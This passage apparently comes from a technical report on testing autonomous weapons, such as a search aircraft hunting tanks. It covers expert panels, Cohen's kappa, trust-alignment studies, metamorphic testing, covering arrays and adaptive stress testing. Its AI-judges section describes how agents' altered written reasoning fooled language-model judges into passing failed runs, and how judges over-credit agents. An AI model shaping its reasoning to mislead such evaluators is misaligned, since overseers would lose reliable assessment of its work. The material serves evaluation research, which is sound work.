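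The judge has to grade the whole run as well as each step, because a step that looks like a mistake on its own may make sense once the later steps are known. For example, an aircraft may turn away from a tank to come back from a direction that endangers fewer people. If a mission has 40 decision points and an expert needs three minutes to grade each one, grading the steps of 100 missions takes 200 hours.

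### Expert panels

According to Porter and colleagues, the military already certifies human tacticians largely by having experts assess their reasoning. When a student makes a questionable decision, the evaluators ask for an explanation, because the student's reasons predict performance in other situations better than the decision alone. Evaluators can't get an explanation from an aircraft unless its engineers have built in a way to provide one. Without one, testers can give the experts a model of how the software sets its goals, but Porter and colleagues consider this a partial remedy at best.

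The tester could give each expert on a panel the orders, the log and the sensor pictures up to the moment of the decision. The experts would rate the run separately, choosing between acceptable, unacceptable and unable to judge, and write down their reasons before comparing answers. The tester would also slip in a few runs with known faults, to check that the experts notice them, and a few duplicates, to check that each expert is consistent.

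Suppose two experts rate 100 runs.

| | Second expert: acceptable | Second expert: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| First expert: acceptable | 60 | 10 |
| First expert: unacceptable | 10 | 20 |

The two experts agree on 80 percent of the runs, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Each expert calls 70 percent of the runs acceptable, so two people judging at random in those proportions would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the experts' agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance.

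kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. With only 100 runs, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.34 to 0.71. Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. If the two experts had agreed on 85 acceptable runs and 5 unacceptable ones, and each had accepted 5 of the other 10 that the other expert rejected, their raw agreement would rise to 90 percent but kappa would fall to 0.44. The tester should therefore publish the whole table with kappa.

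Experts can agree closely and still be wrong. Two pilots from the same training school may overlook the same problem, and both may assume that a machine understood the scene as they did. Porter and colleagues point out that a driving examiner can rely on a sixteen-year-old's eyesight and motor control after a brief check, while testers have to establish a machine's equivalent abilities from scratch.

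### What to do with the disputed runs

The tester should keep the 20 disputed runs, since they may be the most informative of the 100. Reporting a range at first is more honest than asking a third expert to cast a deciding vote, which would produce a single figure but hide the dispute. The range runs from 60 percent acceptable, if all the disputed runs count as failures, to 80 percent, if they all count as passes.

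Next, the tester needs to find out why the experts disagreed. The tester can supply one missing fact or tighter definition at a time and ask for new ratings.

| Cause | Evidence for it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Vague standard | The experts agree once "close to the farmhouse" means within 150 metres | Amend the criterion and rate all 100 runs again |
| Missing information | They agree once they see the picture from the second camera | Add it to the record, and check whether the aircraft had it too |
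| Moral dispute | They accept the same facts and definitions and still disagree | Refer the question to an official or commander with authority to settle it |

All 100 runs must be rated again because a new definition may change verdicts on which the experts had agreed. Suppose those verdicts don't change, and that definitions settle eight of the disputes and extra information settles seven. If 11 of those 15 runs turn out to be acceptable, the range for the share of acceptable runs narrows to between 71 and 76 percent. Until someone with authority has ruled on the five runs still in dispute, they count as failures, and the operating envelope can exclude similar situations.

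Some missing information was never available to anyone, such as whether the tank would drive off. One expert may favour an immediate attack because she expects it to leave, while another expects it to stay. The tester can expose this difference in forecasts by asking each expert how likely the tank is to leave. If they say 80 and 20 percent, they may have the same values. If both say 50 percent and still disagree about attacking immediately, they probably differ over how much risk to the people in the farmhouse is worth taking.

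Research on other kinds of decision suggests that all these causes are real. One public collection of AI agents' runs has two human labels for each safety case, one strict and one lenient. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) reports that the two labels differ in only about 10 percent of the cases. For those cases, deciding how strict to be would settle much of the argument. In medical triage, by contrast, *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) attributes disagreement among experts partly to stable personal traits, such as how far a medic will go to maximise the number of survivors. A clearer rule could make two such medics act alike, but whoever wrote it would have to choose between their values.

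Testers should rule out vague wording and missing facts as causes of a disagreement before they call it a moral one. Otherwise a badly written requirement can go uncorrected because everyone believes the question has no answer.

### Comparison with trusted people: In the Moment

DARPA's research programme In the Moment starts from the premise that experts disagree. Its manager, Matt Turek, explained at the programme's announcement that conventional evaluation needs people to agree on the right outcome before anyone can create ground-truth data (DARPA, 2022). The researchers instead measure how closely an AI's decisions resemble those of a particular trusted person. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes the first application, battlefield triage.

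Cohn and colleagues measured a person's decision style with psychological questionnaires, followed by a series of short scenarios that each forced a choice revealing one attribute. For example, a medic might have to choose between one severely wounded patient and several with moderate injuries. They estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 scenarios per person. That was too many for the experiment, so they used fewer and smoothed the answers into a probability distribution. They then compared this distribution with the AI's using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and, on its usual scale, 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

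Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes one of the AI decision-makers. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and a simple distance formula picks the option closest to the person's profile.

*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, presents results from 64 military medical staff. Participants saw decisions from an AI matched to them, an unmatched baseline and a deliberately mismatched AI, and rated their trust in each. The attributes used for matching included how much a medic favours members of their own unit and how much weight they give to a patient's moral responsibility for the situation. When participants had to delegate to either the matched AI or the baseline, they chose the matched one 85 percent of the time. According to Kitware, 85 percent was also the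 programme's target for its second phase, up from 60 percent.

The link between alignment and trust was weaker, with a correlation of about 0.22, so alignment accounted for only around 5 percent of the variation in trust. A pilot study with 263 untrained civilians also linked alignment to trust. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) found that the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the AI's decision matched the participant's. Explanations helped most when the person already agreed with the AI.

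Participants might also have been reacting to the idea of an AI rather than to its decisions. A British trial in October 2025 dealt with this by telling medics only afterwards that the "medic" they were assessing was an AI. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a government news story from March 2026, describes the trial but gives no results.

These experiments measure whether people would hand over a decision, not whether the decision is acceptable. *ALIGN* (2025) describes a triage AI that its developers set to give great weight to "moral desert". It treated a person who had tried to stop a thief before it treated the thief. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers are treated. An AI that copied a medic who put lightly wounded comrades ahead of a dying enemy would be well aligned with that medic but would break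 the law. Testers should apply the written prohibitions first and compare the system with trusted people only on the choices that remain.

The same method could work for the search aircraft. Suppose a trusted commander considers 100 doubtful targets and attacks 30, waits for a better view of 50 and leaves 20 alone. An aircraft that attacks 40, waits for 50 and leaves 10 has a divergence of about 0.02 from the commander. One that attacks 80, waits for 10 and leaves 10 has a divergence of 0.20. But an aircraft could match the commander's totals, for a divergence of 0, while attacking 30 of the targets on which the commander would have waited, so the tester has to compare individual cases as well as totals.

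Roske and colleagues also warned that holding software to human standards can limit its effectiveness. An aircraft might find a safer approach route that no commander would have considered. A run with a low alignment score should therefore go to the expert panel instead of failing automatically.

### Metamorphic testing

Testers can find some bad decisions without knowing the right ones. In metamorphic testing, they run a system on two related inputs and check whether the outputs are related as they should be. For example, someone who doesn't know the sine of 37 degrees can still test a calculator by checking that it gives the same answer for 143 degrees, because the two sines are equal.

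For the aircraft, one such relation is that adding an irrelevant object to a scene should not change whether it attacks. The tester simulates 100 scenes containing a tank, then repeats each with a haystack 400 metres from the tank. Suppose the decision changes in 11 of the 100 pairs. In one of them, the classifier's score for the tank falls from 0.93 to 0.88, below the threshold of 0.90, so the aircraft makes another pass instead of attacking. The tester can tell that the haystack shouldn't have changed the decision, even without knowing which decision was better.

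Some of those changes could be due to chance, so the tester also reruns the original scenes. If the decision changes in 3 of 100 reruns, the haystack accounts for about 8 of the 11 changes.

An expert has to confirm that the object is irrelevant, because even a power line affects where the aircraft can fly, and a parked car suggests that people are nearby. The tester must also specify what should stay the same. For example, the flight path can change slightly without harm, but the target should not change. Other relations specify which way a result may change, so adding a civilian beside the tank should never make an attack more likely.

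Koopman and colleagues recommend varying test cases at random so that a system can't pass by overfitting to a fixed set. They caution that changing the layout of a traffic scene probably won't reveal whether a classifier has overfitted to how objects look. Testers of the aircraft would need to vary the tank's paint and the lighting as well as the positions of the vehicles.

Metamorphic tests only detect inconsistency. An aircraft passes if it mistakes a tractor for a tank both with and without the haystack, or if it never attacks. A tester should be suspicious if a system passes every metamorphic test but the panel rejects many of its runs.

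### Reference models and action sequences

A reference model is a second program that works out what a good decision would be. It can be much slower than the aircraft's planner because it doesn't have to run during flight. The tester might let it spend an hour comparing thousands of plans for a decision that the aircraft made in a second. If the model's best plan has an 85 percent chance of destroying the tank and the aircraft's plan has an 82 percent chance at no greater risk to civilians, both are defensible. If the aircraft's plan has only a 60 percent chance, the tester investigates.

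The reference model should receive only the information that the aircraft had. If its data include a tank hidden from the aircraft behind a ridge, it will give a low score to an aircraft that reasonably searched somewhere else. The reference model and the aircraft's software also need to be independent, because an error in a shared terrain map would lead both to the same bad plan. Koopman and colleagues argue that any algorithm that decides whether a response is acceptable becomes safety-critical itself. Testers can check the reference model by giving it decisions that experts have already rejected. If it approves them, its agreement with the aircraft is only weak evidence that the aircraft's decisions were acceptable.

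Checking action sequences takes less work. The tester writes down which steps must precede others, and a program searches the log for violations. Suppose an attack has five steps: find the vehicle, identify it, look for people around it, send the operator a position report and release the missile. The aircraft must find the vehicle before it can identify it or look for people nearby, and the release must come last. Of the 120 possible orders, eight comply, and the tester doesn't have to decide which of them is best.

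Richard and colleagues consider this kind of check especially useful when the details vary from run to run but the workflow must stay correct. The check requires an explicit definition of each event in the log. If "look for people" only means that the software ran its person detector, the aircraft could comply with its camera pointing at the sky. If the panel rejects runs that pass the check, the definitions are probably too loose.

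### AI judges

Language models can read far more logs than a panel can. The tester gives the model a record of the run and a rubric (written grading instructions), and the model returns a verdict. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that also retrieve documents, inspect files or the environment, and base their verdicts on what they find. Richard and colleagues cite work in which such judges came close to human reliability on software tasks. They also cite the first expert-labelled benchmark for judges of agents' runs, in which no judge did well on every type of task.

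Weng and colleagues tested whether verdicts depend on the wording of the rubric, in effect a metamorphic test of the judges. They had four small, inexpensive models judge runs by civilian AI agents, and three people confirmed that each rewritten rubric kept its meaning. Rewriting changed up to 9.1 percent of verdicts beyond the changes that appeared when the same prompt was repeated. The biggest effects mostly came from moving a rubric's exceptions to the front. Adding irrelevant details, such as version numbers, changed between 2.5 and 10.5 percent of verdicts.

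The judges did respond to changes in the standard itself. When the researchers replaced a strict rubric with a lenient one, 32 to 71 percent of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. Rewording the rubric changed the verdicts of a larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, no more often than repeating the same prompt did. But its verdicts disagreed in 6.3 percent of comparisons between identical prompts, so a tester should run even a strong judge several times.

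*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a more basic failure. The researchers reversed the meaning of rubrics for health conversations and left the answers unchanged, so every verdict should have reversed. The verdict reversed in only 16.8 percent of pairs with Gemma as the judge and 32.2 percent with Llama. The judges may have fallen back on a general notion of a good answer when the rubric was unusual. That would matter for weapons, because rules of engagement are often unusual.

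An agent's written reasoning can also mislead a judge. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) altered the reasoning in 800 runs by agents that carry out tasks on websites, but left the actions and screenshots unchanged. The rate at which judges passed failed runs rose by up to 90 percent. Warning the judges not to trust the reasoning reduced this error but made them reject more successful runs. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) instead proposes revising the rubric automatically against a small set of runs whose true outcomes are known.

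If the search aircraft's planner doesn't write explanations, there are none to mislead the judge. If a weapon includes a language model that does write them, the tester can require the judge to support each finding with a sensor reading or a logged command. Long records are also hard to judge. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for checking a single requirement against a long record, and concludes that the task needs more robust judges.

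Richard and colleagues recommend AI judges for exploration and triage, but not for certification. Suppose 20 of 1,000 simulated runs are unacceptable, and a judge catches 90 percent of those while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the rest. It flags 67 runs for the experts to read, of which 18 are unacceptable. The other two unacceptable runs are among the 933 that the judge passed. The experts should therefore also read a random sample of the passed runs, although a sample of 100 would have only about a one-in-five chance of including at least one of the two.

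## Choosing combinations of conditions to test

Experts need hours to judge a hundred missions, and the search aircraft's factor table allows 16.8 million test conditions. Testers therefore need a small set of conditions that will still expose most faults. Combinatorial testing is based on the assumption that most failures occur when just a few conditions are combined. If the aircraft misses tanks only when fog and netting are both present, one test with both will reveal the fault, whatever the levels of the other ten factors. Testers call this combined effect a two-way interaction. Since a single test of 12 factors contains 66 pairs of levels, a few dozen tests can include every possible pair.

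### How many conditions a failure needs

The best-known evidence for this premise comes from Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*. They analysed 329 error reports from a NASA system that gathers scientific data, and compared the results with earlier studies. For each failure, they counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger it. If a microwave oven failed only when the power was on "High" and the timer was at 20 minutes, the count would be two.

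| Software in the earlier studies | Finding |
|---|---|
| Medical devices that makers had recalled | Testing all pairs would have revealed 97 percent of 109 flaws; the most complex needed four conditions |
| Mozilla browser and Apache server | One or two conditions triggered over 70 percent of failures; none needed more than six |
| Operating system functions in 15 commercial products | Single values triggered over 80 percent of the errors found |
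| Planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft | Testing all pairs found over 80 percent of two classes of planning bug, but only about half of engine and interface bugs |

In the software reviewed, most failures needed only one condition to trigger them, nearly all needed fewer than five, and none needed more than six. The spacecraft planner is the most similar of these systems to an autonomous weapon, but researchers did not look for failures in it that needed more than two conditions.

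The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn works, calls this pattern the interaction rule. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering all four-way to six-way combinations, but cautions that this does not guarantee finding every defect. Kuhn's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* summarises six studies in which the largest number of conditions involved in a failure was between four and six, and calls the data "certainly not conclusive".

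The ceiling of six may partly reflect which failures people manage to report. The medical study dropped 233 of its initial 342 recalls because the records did not show how many conditions were involved. Failures that are hard to reproduce probably leave worse records. A fault that needs eight particular conditions, each with four equally likely levels, would appear in only one use in 65,536, so it might never be recorded in a bug database.

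### Building a covering array by hand

A covering array is a set of tests in which, for any t factors, every combination of their levels appears at least once. Forbes, Lawrence and colleagues (2008), in *Refining the In-Parameter-Order Strategy for Constructing Covering Arrays*, describe a method that builds these arrays by adding one factor at a time. The method can be done by hand for a small case, such as four factors with two levels each, which has 16 possible combinations and 24 pairs of levels.

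The tester starts with the four combinations of light and weather, then adds a column for decoys. With the entries "none, heated, heated, none", the four tests still cover every pair. The tester then adds a radio column with the entries "working, lost, lost, lost". This leaves three pairs uncovered, because the working radio is never tested at night, never in fog and never with a heated decoy. A fifth test with a working radio, at night, in fog and with a heated decoy, covers all three.

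| Test | Light | Weather | Decoy | Radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | clear | none | working |
| 2 | day | fog | heated | lost |
| 3 | night | clear | heated | lost |
| 4 | night | fog | none | lost |
| 5 | night | fog | heated | working |

Five is the smallest possible number of tests. Programs often fill each cell with whichever level covers the most new pairs. In test 4 that would have been "working", which covers two new pairs instead of one, but the array would then have needed six tests. Such shortcuts are one reason computer-generated arrays can be larger than necessary. Grömping notes in *Covering Arrays for Practitioners* that some of the 21,964 arrays in NIST's library are substantially larger than the best known.

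### Covering the aircraft's 12 factors

The aircraft's 12 factors form 66 pairs, each with 16 combinations of levels, for a total of 1,056 level pairs. They also form 220 triples, each with 64 combinations, for a total of 14,080 level triples. Covering every level pair takes at least 16 tests, because any two factors have 16 combinations and each test can include only one of them. For the same reason, covering every level triple takes at least 64 tests.

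The true minimums are higher. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) lists 21 as the smallest number of tests for pairs of just seven four-level factors, so 12 factors need at least 21. For triples, the tests in fog must cover every pair of the other 11 factors, which takes at least 21 tests. Each of the other three weather levels also needs at least 21, so triples need at least 84 tests in total.

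A tester can cover all the pairs with 28 tests. Sixteen tests are enough to cover every pair among four factors, so the tester arranges the 12 factors in a grid of four columns and three rows. In the first 16 tests, all the factors in a column take the same level number, which covers every pair of factors from different columns. Another 16 tests do the same with the rows. Any two factors are in different columns or different rows, so the 32 tests cover every pair. The tester can arrange for both sets to include the same four tests, in which all 12 factors share a level number, and drop the duplicates to leave 28.

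For triples, a counting argument gives an upper limit. A random test contains any given triple with probability 1/64, so after N random tests the expected number of missing triples is:

14,080 × (63/64)^N

This average falls below one when N reaches 607, so some sets of 607 tests must miss nothing, and 607 tests are enough. The same arguments give limits for larger combinations.

| Combinations to cover | How many there are | Tests needed, at least | Tests needed, at most |
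|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1,056 | 21 | 28 |
| Triples | 14,080 | 84 | 607 |
| Four-way | 126,720 | 336 | 3,003 |
| Six-way | 3,784,704 | 5,376 | about 62,000 |

Testers can also download an array instead of building one. NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* includes a set of 4,295 tests that covers every four-way combination of 12 factors with six levels each. A tester whose factors have only four levels can use it by replacing the two surplus levels with any of the other four, though some of the tests will then be unnecessary.

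The number of tests grows slowly as factors are added. Forbes's program covered every pair of levels across 100 four-level factors in 53 tests. The number grows faster as levels are added, since two ten-level factors alone need 100 tests to cover every pair.

At two live flights a day, 28 tests would take two weeks and 607 would take ten months. A thousand simulators, each running one test a minute, would need about an hour to run the 62,000 tests that cover every six-way combination. No expert panel could judge that many runs, so testing on that scale requires written criteria that a program can check.

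### Removing impossible combinations

Some pairs of conditions in an array cannot occur together, such as a tank driving fast under a pegged net. Excluding that pair also excludes the 40 triples that contain it. The tester cannot simply delete the affected tests, because each also covers other pairs.

Suppose the test range forbids flights in fog with the radio lost. This rules out tests 2 and 4 of the small array. Deleting them would also lose six permitted pairs, such as fog by day. Three new tests restore those pairs:

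- night, clear, no decoy, radio lost
- day, fog, no decoy, radio working
- day, clear, heated decoy, radio lost

The array now has six tests and covers all 23 permitted pairs. A program can handle hundreds of such rules by checking each proposed test before adding it.

Testers have to distinguish combinations of conditions that cannot occur from those that are only inconvenient to test. A test range may forbid radio jamming in fog, but an enemy can still do it, so that pair needs a test in simulation. If testers enter every test-range restriction as a constraint, the report can show complete coverage of "valid" pairs while omitting some of the most dangerous conditions.

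### Measuring what existing tests leave out

Many programmes have flown dozens of missions before anyone proposes an array. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* points out that any set of tests covers some proportion of the possible combinations. Testers can therefore calculate the proportion their past flights cover and plan new flights to fill the gaps. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) defines combinatorial coverage as the share of valid t-way combinations that appear in a set.

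To calculate it, a program lists all 1,056 pairs, marks those that appear in the flight records, and reports the rest. The list of missing pairs is more useful than the percentage, because a manager who saw only the percentage might not realise that the aircraft had never flown in rain, fog or snow. Only 132 pairs involve those conditions, so coverage could reach 87.5 percent even if every flight took place in clear weather.

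Testing every pair of conditions also leaves most triples untested. Each test contains 220 triples, so the 28 tests that cover every pair can include at most 6,160, or 44 percent of all triples.

NIST's *Autonomous Systems* suggests that measuring coverage may be more practical than generating arrays when testers work with a complete vehicle. It also notes that the usual software testing measures, which track the lines and decisions a test has run, don't apply to many machine-learning components. A neural network runs much the same code on every picture, so a single picture could give complete line coverage.

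### Designed experiments and scenario sampling

Covering arrays are good for exposing failures but poor for measuring them. Testers can measure them with a designed experiment, which estimates how much each factor changes a result, such as how many metres of detection range the aircraft loses in fog. One common design is an orthogonal array, in which every combination appears equally often. NIST (2019) explains that orthogonal arrays do not exist for every set of factors. A covering array always exists and never needs more tests than an orthogonal array, because each combination only has to appear at least once.

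The 28 tests in the covering array are too few to estimate the average effect of every factor and pair of factors in the aircraft's table. That would take at least 631 tests, one for each unknown. If one of the 28 tests fails, any of the 66 pairs of conditions in it might be the cause. The tester can rerun it 12 times, changing a different factor each time. If the failure disappears only in the rerun without fog and the rerun without netting, the combination of fog and netting is the likely cause.

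A covering array can miss failures that happen only some of the time. If fog and netting together make the aircraft miss a tank 30 percent of the time, one test will probably not show it. Running that test nine times would give a 96 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once, but running the whole array nine times would take 252 tests. A designed experiment is better when results vary from run to run, there are few factors, and the tester wants to know the size of an effect. A covering array is better when there are many factors and failures recur reliably.

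Scenario sampling estimates how often the aircraft will fail in service. The tester starts from a declared operating envelope, estimates how common each condition in it will be, and draws missions at random in those proportions. Suppose fog is present on 5 percent of expected missions, and the aircraft always fails in fog and never otherwise. About 5 percent of randomly sampled missions would then fail. The covering array uses each weather level in seven of its 28 tests, so 25 percent of its tests would fail, and that figure could not be used to estimate the failure rate in service.

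Sampling often misses rare combinations. If fog occurs on 5 percent of missions and the radio is independently lost on 2 percent, both occur on one mission in 1,000. A sample of 200 missions has only an 18 percent chance of including such a mission, while a covering array for pairs always includes one. Richard and colleagues say a sample can represent all of a system's possible behaviour only if testers can bound or partition that behaviour. They think bounded mission envelopes can still support narrow claims about AI agents, given mature methods. For the search aircraft, such a claim might cover daytime searches of one desert region but not searches of towns.

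Testers can use all three methods in turn. They might run a covering array in simulation to find failures, then use designed experiments to measure the effects of the few factors that matter most, and then fly a random sample of missions to estimate the failure rate.

### Whether the premise holds for learned systems

In conventional code, a fault often depends on two or three explicit conditions, such as low fuel and a silent radio. A neural network computes its score from thousands of pixel values at once, so there is no comparable reason to expect its faults to involve at most six conditions. *TestifAI* (2026) says that combinatorial testing assumes interactions among a few conditions are important. It adds that earlier uses of the method in deep learning produced diverse tests but did not model how interactions affect a system's behaviour.

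In a 2023 comparison using simulated driving, which NIST quotes, Klück and colleagues found that testing three-way combinations of conditions could reveal every type of fault on their list, while random testing and search-based testing did not do so in every experiment. The finding applies to driving functions and to scenarios whose factors the researchers had already identified.

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) test more directly what happens when two changes coincide. They tested four models that answer questions about photographs on 1,500 questions, using five kinds of damage to the picture and five to the wording, each at four strengths. For each question, they tried every kind and strength separately, which took 40 tests, and then all 400 combinations of picture and wording damage.

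Of the questions that the two Qwen models had answered correctly in the original and in all 40 separate tests, they got 29 percent and 26 percent wrong under at least one combination. Fewer than 0.6 percent of the individual combined tests failed, but the failures were spread over many questions. About 90 percent of the failures recurred when the tests were rerun, so chance explains few of them.

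Failures did not always come from the strongest damage. One model correctly answered "black" to a question under all 25 combinations of maximum damage, but answered "brown" when slight blur was combined with a few mistaken characters. Wan and Wang compared ways to use 25 extra tests on each question.

| How testers choose the 25 tests | Share of vulnerable questions found, two Qwen models |
|---|---|
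| At random | 43 to 44% |
| Covering array for pairs | 53 to 57% |
| Strongest damage first | 65 to 68% |
| Combinations that most often broke other models | 80% |

The covering arrays treated the kind and strength of damage to the picture and to the wording as four separate factors. They included every pair of levels, but many failures depended on a particular combination of all four factors. Testers could instead use two factors, with each damaged picture as a level of one and each damaged wording as a level of the other. The same failures would then count as two-way interactions, but covering every pair would take all 400 tests. The number of factors in a failure therefore depends on how testers define them. NIST calls a fatal crash of a self-driving car a four-factor failure because it involved a white truck, a bright sky, and the truck's height and angle, but another analyst could reasonably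 count more or fewer factors.

The experiment varied only four conditions, so it could not show whether learned systems have failures that require a combination of more than six. But the same damage made the models fail on some questions and not others, so the content of the picture and question acted as a further factor with 1,500 levels. For the search aircraft, the equivalent might be the exact shape of a tractor, which no weather or altitude setting describes. The models were also small, with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones might fail less often.

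Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that a combination has to appear only once in a test set to expose many ordinary software faults, but a model learns from repetition. One training picture of a tank in snow at night may have no effect on the classifier. They therefore measured how often each combination appeared in the training data and tested how imbalance in those frequencies affected several classical learning algorithms. In this pilot on one dataset, performance sometimes rose with imbalance and sometimes fell, and standard measures of a feature's importance did not predict which. Adding data did not always help.

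Coverage can still help testers find likely weaknesses. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) compared the combinations in test data with those in training data, mostly using pictures of handwritten digits. The gap between the two sets correlated with the error rate. If the aircraft's training pictures show snow and night but never together, testers should try snowy nights early.

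None of this work shows that failures in learned systems involve at most six conditions. A sensible plan would use high-order arrays for the aircraft's conventional software, such as its mode changes and fuel rules. For the classifier, it would start with an array, testing many different vehicles in each condition, then concentrate on combinations where earlier versions failed.

### Failures that covering arrays miss

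An array covers only the factors on the tester's list. The direction from which the aircraft views a vehicle is not among the 12, so even testing all 16.8 million combinations might miss the angle at which a tractor's front loader looks like a gun barrel. Testers can use log analysis and hazard analysis to find factors to add.

Combining more factors does not expose failures that occur only between the tested values, such as a misidentification that happens at 800 metres but not at 600 or 1,000. Kuhn and colleagues call this kind of testing "pseudoexhaustive" when variables are continuous, because it relies on equivalence classes, which are ranges of values assumed to produce the same behaviour. Testers can change the values between rounds, for example by flying at 550 metres in one and 700 in the next.

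The order and timing of events matter too. Kuhn and colleagues warned that the method may be less effective for real-time software that depends on sequences of events. Ten events, such as losing the radio and entering attack mode, can occur in 3,628,800 orders. A tester can cover both orders of every pair of events with just two tests, by running one sequence and then its reverse. But the aircraft in the barn scenario fires on the bus only if the tank is hidden for less than two seconds, so the tester must also include the time the tank is hidden as a factor.

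An adversary can look for combinations that the tests left out. The 28-test array omits at least 56 percent of triples, and one of them, perhaps a heated decoy in snow with a false navigation signal, might defeat the aircraft. Keeping the test list secret helps only until the enemy starts experimenting. Testers can shuffle the level numbers before each round, which still covers every pair and adds new triples. However, they still choose every test in a round before seeing any results. An enemy can watch a near miss and try something slightly different, and testers can do the same with adaptive search.

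## Searching for failures and proving their absence

In adaptive search, testers use the result of each simulated run to choose the next one. They concentrate most of their runs near suspected failures instead of covering the factor table evenly. In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a particular failure cannot occur in any situation that a model describes, however many situations there are.

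A search repeats four steps:

1. Run a scenario in simulation.
2. Score how close the run came to a failure.
3. Choose the next scenario, usually by making a small change to one that came close.
4. Repeat until the computing budget runs out.

The margin by which a run satisfies a temporal-logic criterion makes a good score. Take the rule against releasing a missile with a civilian within 150 metres, and suppose the nearest civilian in three runs is 410, 260 and 190 metres away at release. All three runs pass, but the third is the best place to look for a failure, so the search program might rerun it with the civilian moved slightly or the release delayed. The program also needs to try unrelated scenarios now and then, or it will keep finding versions of the same failure.

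### Adaptive stress testing

Almost any system will fail if conditions are bad enough. A driverless car can't avoid an oncoming car that swerves into its lane at the last moment, and engineers learn little from a search that returns only cases like this. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore describes a search for the most likely failure. A search program that learns from rewards controls the disturbances, such as gusts or other pilots' manoeuvres, while the system under test responds as it normally would.

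| When | Reward |
|---|---|
| At each time step | The logarithm of the probability of the disturbance |
| At the end, if the system failed | A fixed bonus |
| At the end, if it did not fail | Minus the distance by which it missed failing |

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the failure with the highest total is the most probable one. Suppose the aircraft crashes either after three gusts that each have a probability of 1 in 10, or after a single gust with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The three gusts total −6.9 and the single gust scores −9.2, so the program reports the three gusts.

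The program doesn't need access to the system's code or internal state, so it suits testers who receive software from a contractor and can't inspect it. It can work by choosing the seeds for the simulator's random number generator, and anyone who reuses those seeds will reproduce the failure exactly.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, which tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They counted a near collision whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 encounters between three. Random sampling found none in a comparison on two-aircraft encounters with equal computing time. The 18 percent is not an accident rate, because the encounters began in positions likely to lead to a near collision and the program then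 searched for one.

Many of the failures required pilots to fly in ways they rarely do, such as climbing hard when told to descend. A more useful failure occurred in some three-aircraft encounters, where ACAS X sent every aircraft conflicting messages and then instructed all three to follow the same climb rate. The developers already knew of this flaw, so the search had independently found a real problem. For the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, nobody can tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search missed it.

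The method can also compare two systems by giving both the same disturbances and rewarding the search for cases in which only one fails. Searching from 2,700 starting positions for each system, it found 28 paths to a near collision when ACAS X was the system under test and 39 when its predecessor was. Testers could use the same comparison to check whether a software update has introduced new failures.

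Likelihood is a poor guide to what an enemy will do. If jamming is rare in peacetime records, the search will favour failures that don't involve jamming, even if an enemy would use it often. Scheidt (2016), in *A Holistic Look at Testing Autonomous Systems*, warned that statistical analysis is invalid in adversarial conditions without an accurate model of how the adversary thinks. Testers can still reward the search for choosing likely weather, but drop that reward for anything the enemy controls.

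### The Range Adversarial Planning Tool

Live tests are expensive, and testers learn little from flying a mission whose result they can already predict. In *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017) describe the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, software that looks for performance boundaries, where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in the result. They built it at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and installed it at a US Navy undersea warfare centre.

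The search software was tested on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to reach a goal and return before its battery ran out. Three square obstacles, each 400 metres wide, could move east-west and north-south, which gave six variables. After each round of runs, the software fits a statistical model that predicts the results of untried scenarios and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then picks new scenarios to run where the predicted result changes steeply and the uncertainty is high.

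Mullins and colleagues tested the search on mathematical functions whose boundaries they already knew. It covered nearly the whole boundary in under half as many runs as Latin hypercube sampling, a standard way to spread tests evenly. It needed many more runs with three variables than with two, so adaptive search makes large test spaces more manageable but doesn't remove the difficulty.

In *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019) give an example in which a shift of 0.01 in an obstacle's map coordinate determines whether the vehicle collides or returns safely. To study outcomes that vary by chance, they also ran 40,000 scenarios ten times each, with random currents and a drifting navigation system, and used the results to build noisy test functions. As noise blurred the boundaries, the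 search gradually lost its advantage until it was just spreading its samples evenly. Measured quantities, such as the closest distance to a waypoint, remained informative after pass-or-fail results had become mostly noise.

### A boundary search for the tractor mistake

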